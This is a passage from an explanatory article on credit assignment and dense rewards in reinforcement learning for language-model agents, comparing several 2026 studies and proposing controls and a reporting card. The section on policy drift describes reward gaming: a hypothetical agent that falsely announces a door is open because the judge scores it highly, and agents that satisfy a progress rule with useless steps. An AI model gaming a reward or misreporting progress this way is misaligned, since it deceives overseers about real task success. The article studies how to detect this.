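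A comparison with return would have exposed the problem. Every success ends with a purchase, so the 89 episodes without one all failed. If any episodes succeeded, the success rate in the 39 episodes with a purchase was therefore about 3.3 times (128/39) the rate over all 128 episodes. Average return was almost certainly higher after buying than after searching.

The scores reflected how often the untrained agent bought the wrong item, and training on them made the agent buy less. A policy with separate preferences for each page could learn to avoid the wrong purchases and keep making the right ones. A language model uses the same weights on every page, so training against many wrong purchases probably makes right ones less likely too.

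Fan and colleagues addressed this by comparing each step only with steps that have the same type of page and action. A purchase now gets positive credit if it scores above the average purchase for that task. Unlike an ordinary baseline, this average depends on the action, so subtracting it changes the average update. It removes the average difference between the judge's scores for buying and browsing, so the model learns which to choose only from the outcome.

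The adjustment would also remove good preferences. If taking the key and searching counted as different kinds, and the judge always scored them 0.9 and 0.4, both credits would be zero. Fan and colleagues also lowered w from 1 to 0.3 on WebShop, because the agent learned to buy late when w was 1. They chose both settings on short pilot runs, so the WebShop gain is evidence for the adjusted credit, not for the judge's raw scores.

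### Gains without a better ranking

When all runs of a task fail, a model trained with GRPO learns almost nothing from them, so even a crude score that varies between runs may help. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, tried to separate this benefit from the benefit of crediting the right steps. They collected one batch of episodes from a customer-service agent and made a single update from that batch with each kind of credit, limiting every update to the same size. The table gives the average score on new tasks, counting partial success.

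| Credit | Score |
|---|---|
| No update | 0.522 |
| Success or failure, same for all steps | 0.484 |
| Partial progress, same for all steps | 0.563 |
| Partial progress, on the steps that made it | 0.510 |
| Partial progress, on random steps | 0.513 |

Measuring partial progress helped, and a version with only three levels did almost as well, at 0.560. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to having some signal in groups where every run fails. Concentrating the credit on the steps that made measurable progress removed the gain, and concentrating it on randomly chosen steps did no worse.

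They attribute this to progress being visible only when the agent changed the database. In 98% of episodes, this put all the credit on one step, although success took a chain of five to eight tool calls. In the key-and-door task, this would be like crediting the agent for opening the door but not for taking the key. On another benchmark, concentrating credit on the steps with visible progress lowered success by 3.6 points, and concentrating it on random steps lowered success by 3.4 points. In a further experiment with the total credit held fixed, the drop in success shrank as the credit covered more of the chain, and it disappeared once every tool call received some.

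None of these signals came from a language model, which could also credit steps that only look something up. But the experiment shows a dense signal can beat a sparse one without identifying the steps that mattered. A paper that compared only those two signals would not show whether the dense one had identified those steps.

Extra signal in failed groups can also harm training. Many versions of GRPO divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight runs in a group fail but four receive a bonus of 0.001, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, exactly as if four runs had succeeded. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) formalises this effect and links it to the collapse of agents trained with rewards for accurate predictions. The minimum of 0.1 in DM-PRM's formula guards against it, since the same difference between scores would give credits of only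 ±0.005.

A method can also bring a large gain while its credit contains serious errors. GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimization) compares the later returns of runs that pass through the same state. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* that GiGPO reaches 87.5% on ALFWorld, against 72.8% for GRPO, but they also show that it over-rewards rare actions that happen to succeed. In their example, eight runs visit the same state. Seven take action A, of which six succeed, and one takes action B and succeeds. GiGPO subtracts the average return of 0.875 and divides by the standard deviation. B therefore receives +0.38 for its single success, while the credits for A average −0.05, so the update favours B.

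Li and colleagues pull estimates based on few samples towards the state's average, and give less weight to states where returns vary widely after the same action. With these changes, success rose to 92.7%. GiGPO could therefore gain almost 15 points while its estimates still had errors, and correcting those errors added another five points.

Conversely, good credit can fail to improve results when methods are compared at equal tokens or training time. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with credit estimated from rollouts. They cut each solution in five places and sampled four continuations from each cut. After equal numbers of updates, training with this credit was 1.5 percentage points ahead of GRPO. But the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens. With equal tokens, GRPO made 584 updates instead of 50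 and finished 14.3 points ahead. With equal training time, it finished 7.8 points ahead.

The comparison agent's settings alone can produce an apparent gain. Singh and colleagues found that, on one model, choosing problems of medium difficulty raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while doubling GRPO's learning rate raised it by 1.9. *RLVP* (2026) similarly concludes that the benefit of a dense reward depends on the optimiser as well as the signal.

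Better exploration could plausibly explain DM-PRM's gains on ALFWorld. Under the wording of the judge's question, visiting an unsearched place counts as progress. Agents trained with DM-PRM spent 37.5% of their steps going to new places, compared with 14.0% for GRPO. Because the objects are hidden around a household, searching more places would help even if the judge couldn't tell which cupboards were promising.

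Fan and colleagues tested one replacement for the judge, a rule that credited every valid step that had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier one. In single runs, success in familiar rooms after 60 iterations was 11.4% with the rule, 37.1% with GRPO alone and 72.1% with DM-PRM. So the content of the judge's answers matters, but a rule that rewarded reaching new places would have been a stronger baseline.

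### Better agents, similar steps

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (November 2026) used agents trained with GRPO to test whether an agent that succeeds more often also takes better steps. They put the trained and untrained models in the same states and sampled 16 actions from each. In the grid game FrozenLake, they computed the exact Q of each action under the best possible continuation. In a programming task, they scored each step by the share of unit tests that the code passed.

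The trained model did better in only 42.8% of FrozenLake states and 46.8% of programming states, and its average quality was no higher. But after a deliberately inserted error, it did better in 65.7% and 67.3% of states, respectively. It also did better late in episodes. During training on the programming task, the average reward for whole episodes rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

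These measures are limited because a step that gathers information may pass no tests, and the best action for a perfect player may not be best for the agent. But they show that higher success can come mostly from recovering after mistakes, so a training gain can't be used to measure average step quality.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the trained model's advantage shrank or reversed when they allowed fewer turns. The step limit can change the ranking of credit signals too. In familiar ALFWorld rooms, Fan and colleagues' DM-PRM agents solved 90.0% of tasks within 50 steps and GiGPO's solved 86.3%. Within 10 steps, GiGPO's agents solved 62.9% and DM-PRM's solved 53.4%.

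### Controls that separate the causes

Each alternative explanation suggests a control run:

| Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Any signal helps when all runs fail | Shuffle the scores among all steps of the task's runs |
| The scores only separate good episodes from bad ones | Shuffle the scores within each episode |
| The judge only favours certain kinds of action | Give each step the average score of its kind |
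| The agent explores more | Replace the judge with a rule that credits new places |
| The scores repeat the outcome | Remove the outcome from the log |
| The comparison agent learns too slowly or gets less training | Retune its learning rate; match updates, tokens and time |

If the control brings the same gain as the real scores, the gain doesn't depend on the information that the control removed. Zhou and colleagues recommend shuffled credit as a default control, with the number of credited steps unchanged. Runs also need enough repetitions. Zhou and colleagues used up to 32 for one comparison, while Haiyue Zhang's inconclusive training experiment used three.

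Beating every control would show that the placement of the scores carries useful information, but not that a score of 0.9 means a return of 0.9 or that the judge is right about steps the agent rarely takes.

### After the policy has moved

Training also changes which steps the agent takes, moving it towards whatever the judge overrates. Suppose the agent in state A can also announce that the door is already open. This ends the episode with no reward, but the judge gives it a score of 1. The untrained agent does this 1% of the time and otherwise chooses equally between the key (0.9) and searching (0.4). A check on 100 first steps has a 37% chance of containing no announcement, and the judge would then correctly rank the key above searching.

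Suppose training maximises the judge's score, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original policy π₀. The resulting probabilities are proportional to π₀ exp(score/β). With the same judge, the agent makes the false announcement about 5% of the time when β = 0.1 and 75% of the time when β = 0.02.

Fan and colleagues' rule failed in much the same way. It helped at first, but the agent then learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without helping with the task. DM-PRM's judge scored such steps low, and they almost disappeared, but the mix of steps also changed quickly under DM-PRM. By iteration 17 of one run, looking and examining had fallen from 1,359 steps to 6, and first visits to a place had risen from 569 to 1,396. A check on the first iteration therefore covers very different steps from those the judge scores later.

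Fan and colleagues report that a failed episode almost never had a higher mean score than the median successful episode, which they offer as evidence that the agents weren't merely pleasing the judge. The evidence is weak because the judge knew which episodes had failed.

Credit computed from returns can also get worse. GiGPO's error comes from uneven sampling of actions at repeated states. Li and colleagues found that the share of repeated states with uneven sampling rose from 9% to 28% during training, because a better policy repeats the same action and rarely tries the others.

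Repeating a check during training helps, but the check can keep passing while the agent gets worse. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues gave the rollout credit a very high weight. The part of the update that only step-level credit could supply stayed closely aligned with an independent estimate (cosine of at least 0.969), while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. They suspect over-optimisation, which a test of direction can't detect. Any check made during training therefore has to include the true success rate.

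### What to report

Few papers report enough to rule out the other explanations. In an audit of 42 papers on credit assignment, Chenchen Zhang found that 39 included an ablation of the credit mechanism, but only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget. Ten repeated the training, and 21 gave no measure of uncertainty.

Zhang proposes a reporting checklist and a standard form, the CA-ID Card, on which researchers state exactly what they claim their credit measures. The last column below applies the card to DM-PRM on ALFWorld.

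| Field | What to state | DM-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and target | What receives credit, and compared with what | One turn, compared with all steps of the task's runs |
| State | What the comparison restores, matches or observes | A text log with shortened observations |
| Source | A rerun, a matched log or a model's estimate | A model's estimate |
| What follows | Later policy, horizon, reward and randomness | The question specifies no policy or horizon |
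| Support and uncertainty | Overlap of actions, repetitions, intervals | Three training runs, no reruns of single steps |
| Use in training | How the credit enters the update | Added to the advantage with weight 1 |

Each entry on the card also needs a test that could refute it. For the source, the test compares the model's estimates with exact replays on a shared subset of steps. For the use in training, it is an ablation that keeps the model, data, optimiser and number of episodes the same.

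Zhang also outlines a shared benchmark that would include reasoning tasks with restored model states and repeated continuations, agent tasks with decision points that experimenters can restore, and multi-agent tasks in which experimenters change a role or a message. Every method would get equal computation, and the reference would be a measured difference in return under stated conditions, reported with an interval and a noise floor from repeating identical branches. The benchmark is still only an outline, and no independent authors or reviewers have yet tested the card.
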